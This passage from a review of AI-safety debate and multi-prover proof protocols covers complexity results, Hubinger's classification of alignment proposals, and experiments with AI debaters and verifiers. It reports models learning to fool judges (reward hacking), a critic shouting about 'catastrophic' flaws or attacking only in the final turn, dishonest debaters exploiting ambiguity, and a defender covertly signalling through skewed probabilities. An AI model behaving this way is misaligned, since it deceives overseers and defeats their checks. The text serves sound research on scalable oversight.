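The protocol also rules out some good arguments. The contract is sound only if all 500 passages are correct, so $\rho=500$, and with a limit of 4 its defender would lose even if they all were. Li and colleagues consider such a limit natural, because one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong. They also proved that no other method that treats the person as a black box can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least $\rho$ at every level, exposing a false claim with any such method takes on the order of $\rho^d$ human judgements, including any that the second debater looks up for itself.

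*Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) research agenda, lists the weaknesses of prover-estimator debate. The proof that a good estimator exists relies on an exponential-time algorithm. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the prover must estimate probabilities accurately to know which sub-claim to dispute. Most real arguments also have at least one unstable point, such as the initial interpretation of the question.

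AISI asks whether a new protocol could bring back counterarguments and cross-examination without bringing back obfuscated arguments, and whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help. Li and colleagues give the second debater an active part again, but with ideas from query complexity rather than multi-prover proofs. Their lower bound also limits what a multi-prover technique could add. A technique that relies on arithmetisation would have to open the black box, which Li and colleagues think implausible for human judgement. A technique that only isolates copies, as cross-examination does, would still need about as many human judgements if nobody could predict those judgements.

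### Unstable play and dishonest debaters

Barnes and colleagues suspect that cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither debater could improve on by changing only its own. A dishonest debater benefits if its copies agree with each other but its opponent, also a copy of it, cannot predict them. They compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players, where teammates lose if they choose differently and cannot agree in secret. A team that always chooses rock loses to paper, and teammates who each choose at random differ two times in three. Training on such a game might never converge.

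An honest debater does not have this problem if its strategy wins whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues prove that an honest debater has such a strategy on either side of their protocol. In prover-estimator debate, every dishonest strategy has a winning reply, but the reply may differ for each one, and the estimator has to find it. Li and colleagues expect their kind of equilibrium to be much easier to reach in training.

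A judge may also face two dishonest debaters. Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that one debater never lies or misleads, so that catching a debater in a lie decides the debate. They admit that this assumption may be false, but argue that if honesty beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time, the best strategy is honest, and how the judge decides between two liars does not matter.

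This reply concerns debaters who already play optimally. A model in training may start out dishonest, and the judge's verdicts may not reward it for becoming slightly more honest. One commenter on the report suggested that the debater who lies more will usually be caught first, which would reward small improvements. But a judge who disqualifies debaters for any mistake may also reward pedantry about irrelevant points. None of this helps if the debaters collude.

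Even a debater who wins with a true claim may have another aim. In the protocol for random judgements, the verifier has to tolerate small errors in the stated probabilities. Holland and colleagues show that a defender can state probabilities slightly too high or too low to send the verifier information unrelated to the claim. The defender can send an amount of information proportional to the number of rounds without becoming less likely to win. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the cross-examiner check for persistent deviations across several rounds, which reduces but does not eliminate the information the defender can send this way.

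### Complexity classes and trained models

Evan Hubinger compared proposals for training AI systems by complexity class in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020). He assumes that training produces an optimal model, and that a person can solve any polynomial-time problem and consult the model. A proposal "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, the person can follow a strategy under which any optimal model gives correct answers. His list follows, with a later correction.

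- P: imitation learning, which trains a model to copy a person.
- PSPACE: public debate.
- EXP: amplification, which trains a model to copy or satisfy a person who can consult the model; recursive reward modelling, in which people judge a model's behaviour with the help of other models; and market making, in which one model predicts what a person will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.
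- NEXP: debate with cross-examination.
- R, the problems that some algorithm can always decide: amplification and market making with pointers.

These are lower bounds, so a proposal may work for a larger complexity class than the one given here. Hubinger, for example, first placed amplification and recursive reward modelling in PSPACE, then moved them up to EXP.

One reader of the list argued that physical machines cannot in practice solve problems outside P, so no trained model will be optimal for a proposal that reaches PSPACE. Since the safety arguments for these proposals are about optimal models, they would not show that any real model is safe. Hubinger agreed that the arguments may not carry over to trained models. He did not think this counted against the proposals, but said that one would need guarantees that hold for non-optimal models.

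Another reader took the complexity classes as an analogy, since they describe how effort grows with the size of a problem, while people have fixed limits. Satisfiability is NP-complete and multiplication is in P, yet a person can solve a satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses and cannot multiply a trillion numbers. In this reader's view, the proofs matter because they show how a proposal could get more out of a model than a person could check alone, and knowing that the best possible model would be honest is still useful.

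The first reader's objection is serious for cross-examination, because its proof for NEXP requires debaters who can search through exponentially many conditions. The objection is weaker against doubly-efficient debate, where the honest debater can win with polynomial effort. Training may still fail to find the honest strategy, but a real model could carry it out.

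## What experiments with AI provers have found

*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) directly tested a protocol with two isolated provers, using neural networks as the provers and the verifier. The verifier had to learn what to ask by training on claims whose truth or falsity was already known, whereas in the theorems its questions are designed in advance.

### A proof system as a goal for training

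Let $\epsilon_c$ be the highest probability with which the verifier rejects any true claim, and $\epsilon_s$ the highest probability with which it accepts any false one. Hammond and Adam-Day give the two sides these goals:

$$\text{verifier: minimise } \epsilon_c+\epsilon_s,\qquad \text{provers: minimise } \epsilon_c-\epsilon_s .$$

The provers therefore try to get the verifier to accept whether or not the claim is true. Hammond and Adam-Day call a proof system valid if $\epsilon_c+\epsilon_s<1$. A verifier that ignores the claim and tosses a coin just misses this standard because its errors add up to exactly 1. The standard is low but useful, because a verifier that meets it can reduce its errors by repeating the test. For example, if a verifier accepts every true claim at least 70% of the time and every false one at most 40% of the time, it can run the test many times and accept the claim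 only if at least 55% of the runs accept.

They prove that, with one prover, a proof system is valid exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium led by the verifier. In such an equilibrium, the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover gives nearly its best reply, and the verifier could not do much better by committing to a different strategy. They prove the same for two provers that choose their strategies together and share random bits.

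The theorem provides a goal for training but does not guarantee that training will reach it. Its proof defines "approximate" so that the verifier is close enough to its best strategy exactly when its two errors add up to less than 1. The theorem therefore mostly restates the definition of a proof system in the language of games.

The goal is hard to reach because it concerns the error on the worst claim, while ordinary training reduces the average error. Hammond and Adam-Day illustrate the difference with an older protocol in which the prover sends one message. Their example has four possible claims, one of which comes up at least a third of the time. The verifier with the best average score concentrates on that common claim, and its worst errors then add up to 1 or more. Hammond and Adam-Day propose methods for training on the worst case but did not use the more advanced ones in their experiments.

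### Comparing two graphs

The first experiment used 10,000 pairs of graphs with 7 to 11 vertices each. Half the pairs were isomorphic, and the verifier had to decide whether each pair was. The provers and the verifier were small neural networks that exchanged the names of vertices. Each layer updated the network's description of every vertex using the descriptions of that vertex's neighbours. The provers had five such layers and the verifier had two.

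Hammond and Adam-Day chose the graphs so that a verifier with two layers, working alone, could not tell 70% of the non-isomorphic pairs from isomorphic ones. If it called all those pairs isomorphic, it would be right on the isomorphic half and on 30% of the other half, or 65% of all pairs.

The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly with one prover. It did not improve with two provers, in a debate, or with a prover that sends a single message. The results are averages over ten training runs with different random starting points.

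Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the one-prover result to an easy strategy for this task. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph and asks for its counterpart in the other. If the prover can name a similar vertex, the graphs are probably isomorphic. A verifier that sends no messages cannot use this strategy, and Hammond and Adam-Day say it is harder to learn with two provers.

A verifier with two provers could ignore one of them and do as well as a verifier with one, so the failure shows a weakness in the training, not in the protocol. More data might have helped, since the one-prover verifier improved abruptly when the number of examples reached 10,000.

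The experiments also included a zero-knowledge version with one prover. This version added a second verifier, which tries to extract extra information from the prover, and a simulator, which tries to imitate that verifier's conversations with the prover without talking to the prover itself. The prover tended to leak less information when its training gave more weight to secrecy.

### Finding subtle bugs

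In the second experiment, which is closer to practical use, the verifier has to decide whether a Python program matches a written description of what it should do. Hammond and Adam-Day took 4,877 programming problems with correct solutions and had GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into a copy of each solution. Half the bugs changed no more than seven characters. Every altered program was still valid Python but failed at least one of the problem's tests.

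Hammond and Adam-Day used GPT-4o for the provers and GPT-4o-mini for the verifier, and limited messages to 150 words. They instructed the provers to argue for acceptance even if the program was wrong. After each of eight rounds, they fine-tuned the models on the conversations that had earned the models a reward. They kept a tenth of the problems, about 980 programs, for the final test.

The baseline was a verifier trained to judge the programs alone. Every protocol improved on it modestly. The one-prover and two-prover protocols gained the most, about 11% in accuracy each, so the second prover brought no clear benefit on this measure.

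The second prover seemed to help more with the worst cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained models ten times on each test program and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time, and the two-prover protocol had the fewest.

This count is only a rough guide to soundness. A program that fools the verifier 80% of the time has an 11% chance of fooling it ten times in a row, so the count misses most such programs. It also includes correct programs that the verifier always rejects. Hammond and Adam-Day report that the one-prover and two-prover verifiers rejected fewer correct programs than the others. Their advantage may therefore come more from better completeness than from better soundness.

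Part of the gain also came from how the baseline was trained. The lone verifier and the verifier in debates rejected too many programs at the start. They learned only from their correct verdicts, most of which were rejections, so training made the bias worse. Debate also put the defender at a disadvantage, because the defender has to vouch for every line while an attacker has to point to only one bug.

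In a second training scheme, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's verdicts with the correct answers, starting with 80% of the conversations and ending with none. The lone verifier became much more accurate, while the average accuracy of the protocols changed little, so their advantage must have shrunk. Every protocol had fewer programs on which the verifier always failed, and debate did particularly well.

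It is also unclear how much the verifier used the second prover to check the first. Hammond and Adam-Day print a conversation from before training in which the verifier twice asks the two provers about different parts of the program. It never asks both the same question, so it has little to compare when it accepts. In the clause-variable game, by contrast, the verifier always compares the values that the two provers give for the same variable.

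Three other things remain untested. Hammond and Adam-Day trained the provers and the verifier together, but did not then fix the verifier and train new provers to get past its comparisons, although soundness has to hold against such provers. They also did not test how much damage information leaking between the provers would do. Nor did they test work far beyond the verifier's understanding. The bugs were hard for GPT-4o-mini to find, but the programs were short exercises. Much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so the figures may not hold for current systems.

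### Cross-examination with people

The 2019 debates run by Barnes and colleagues used people in place of AI models. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems. One debater defended the right answer and the other a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

The researchers first planned to show written debates to online workers and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines: their guesses before reading anything, and their answers after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges questioned the debaters for about an hour.

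Dishonest debaters also exploited ambiguity in debates about physics, as in the earlier example about primes. One argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg displaces more water, so water spills over the edge of the tub. The ice alone does displace more water, but water would spill only if the ice and air together displaced more, and they do not.

Cross-examination requires earlier copies of a debater, which is impossible with people, so Barnes and colleagues had the debaters replay part of the debate instead. If a debater gave an unexpected answer under cross-examination, both debaters returned to the earlier statement, the one being questioned committed to an answer, and they replayed the debate from there. This works only if both debaters act in good faith, so it does not test whether isolation catches people who want to cheat.

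Barnes and colleagues also designed, but did not test, a version with teams of two, in which one member of each team leaves the room. The questioned team's absent member later reads the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the same question their teammate answered. The challengers' absent member then reads both answers, and the challengers win the debate if that member correctly guesses which answer came from the person who had been outside. A reader pointed out that any team expecting to lose should make such a challenge, since a blind guess is right half the time.

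They report that cross-examination "seems to help in practice", but give no accuracy figures with or without it. The trials are useful for finding ways in which debates fail, but they don't establish the size of any effect.

### Training models to debate

Other experiments let the provers see each other's arguments, so they test debate rather than isolated provers. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for its answer. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, Kenton and others found in 2024 that debate beat consultancy but helped judges only a little compared with deciding alone. Kenton's team suggested that the benefit was small partly because they had not trained the models to debate.

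In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate by having them argue against copies of themselves about questions with known answers. Judges became more accurate, whereas an earlier attempt to train debaters had found no significant gain. Training consultants did not have the same benefit.

Debate can also train a model that will later answer without an opponent. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes such an experiment at Google DeepMind. One model solves a mathematics problem, a second criticises the solution, and a third judges whether the solution is correct. The judge's verdict determines the reward. In the baseline, the judge sees only the solution. After training, only the first model's solution matters.

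In the baseline, the judge's rewards kept rising while true accuracy soon peaked and then fell, because the model had learned to fool the judge. With debate, accuracy rose further and then levelled off. Debate's peak accuracy closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline's peak and the peak from training with the right answers. If those two peaks were 60% and 80%, for example, debate would reach 69%.

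The difference may matter more where nobody has the right answers, because a developer would not know when to stop training the baseline and could easily miss its peak. The timing matters less when the curve is level.

The critic also learned to fool the judge by writing in capitals and insisting that solutions contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. In preliminary runs without a limit on the length of its visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. The team kept the limit, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton concede that it might also prevent some substantive objections.

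Similar behaviour appeared in a July 2026 experiment, also on competition mathematics. Copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B proposed and criticised solutions, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. Debate training made the proposals more accurate than consultancy did, but less accurate than training with the right answers did. The judge also increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer of two debate formats, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then attack it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a judge as strong as the debaters, the training methods gave similar results. Each result came from a single training run, so the ranking of the methods is tentative.

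A stronger attack on a correct answer may still lead the proposer to better solutions, which is all that matters if one discards the debate afterwards. But it makes the verdict a poor test of whether any particular claim is true, and the purpose of a multi-prover proof is to provide that verdict.

The evidence on the length of debates is mixed. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested models on code, logic and mathematics without training them to win. The critic could agree with a solution, and both sides saw the reasoning behind it. Adding rebuttals to the solution and the critic's opening speech did not improve the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions. If 90% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 0.47.

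Longer debates did help in another 2026 experiment, in which Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini produced many arguments and kept those that a weaker judge scored highest. Where this selection led to arguments that fooled the judge, extra rounds reduced the problem. This is compatible with the earlier result, since rebuttals may be useful only against a strong effort to mislead the judge. Optimising the critic as well as the proposer made no measurable difference.

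In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator debate described earlier, on questions about long texts with checkable answers. They took care to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still describe the outcome as a case of misaligned incentives.

### What a sound test should measure

A test of a protocol with isolated AI provers should report at least the following.

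- How often honest provers get true claims accepted, and separately how often dishonest provers get false ones accepted. A single accuracy figure can improve while soundness gets worse.
- The rate of false acceptances after the verifier's strategy is fixed and new provers have trained against it until they stop improving.
- The same rate when each prover can read the other's conversation. If it does not rise, isolation is contributing nothing.
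- How fast the rate rises when the experimenters let the provers exchange a known number of bits.
- The accuracy of the verifier alone, with equally good training and as much computing time, including on tasks where it does little better than chance.
- The number of false claims tested. Even if the verifier accepts none of them, it takes about 300 independent tests to be 95% confident that the error is below 1%.
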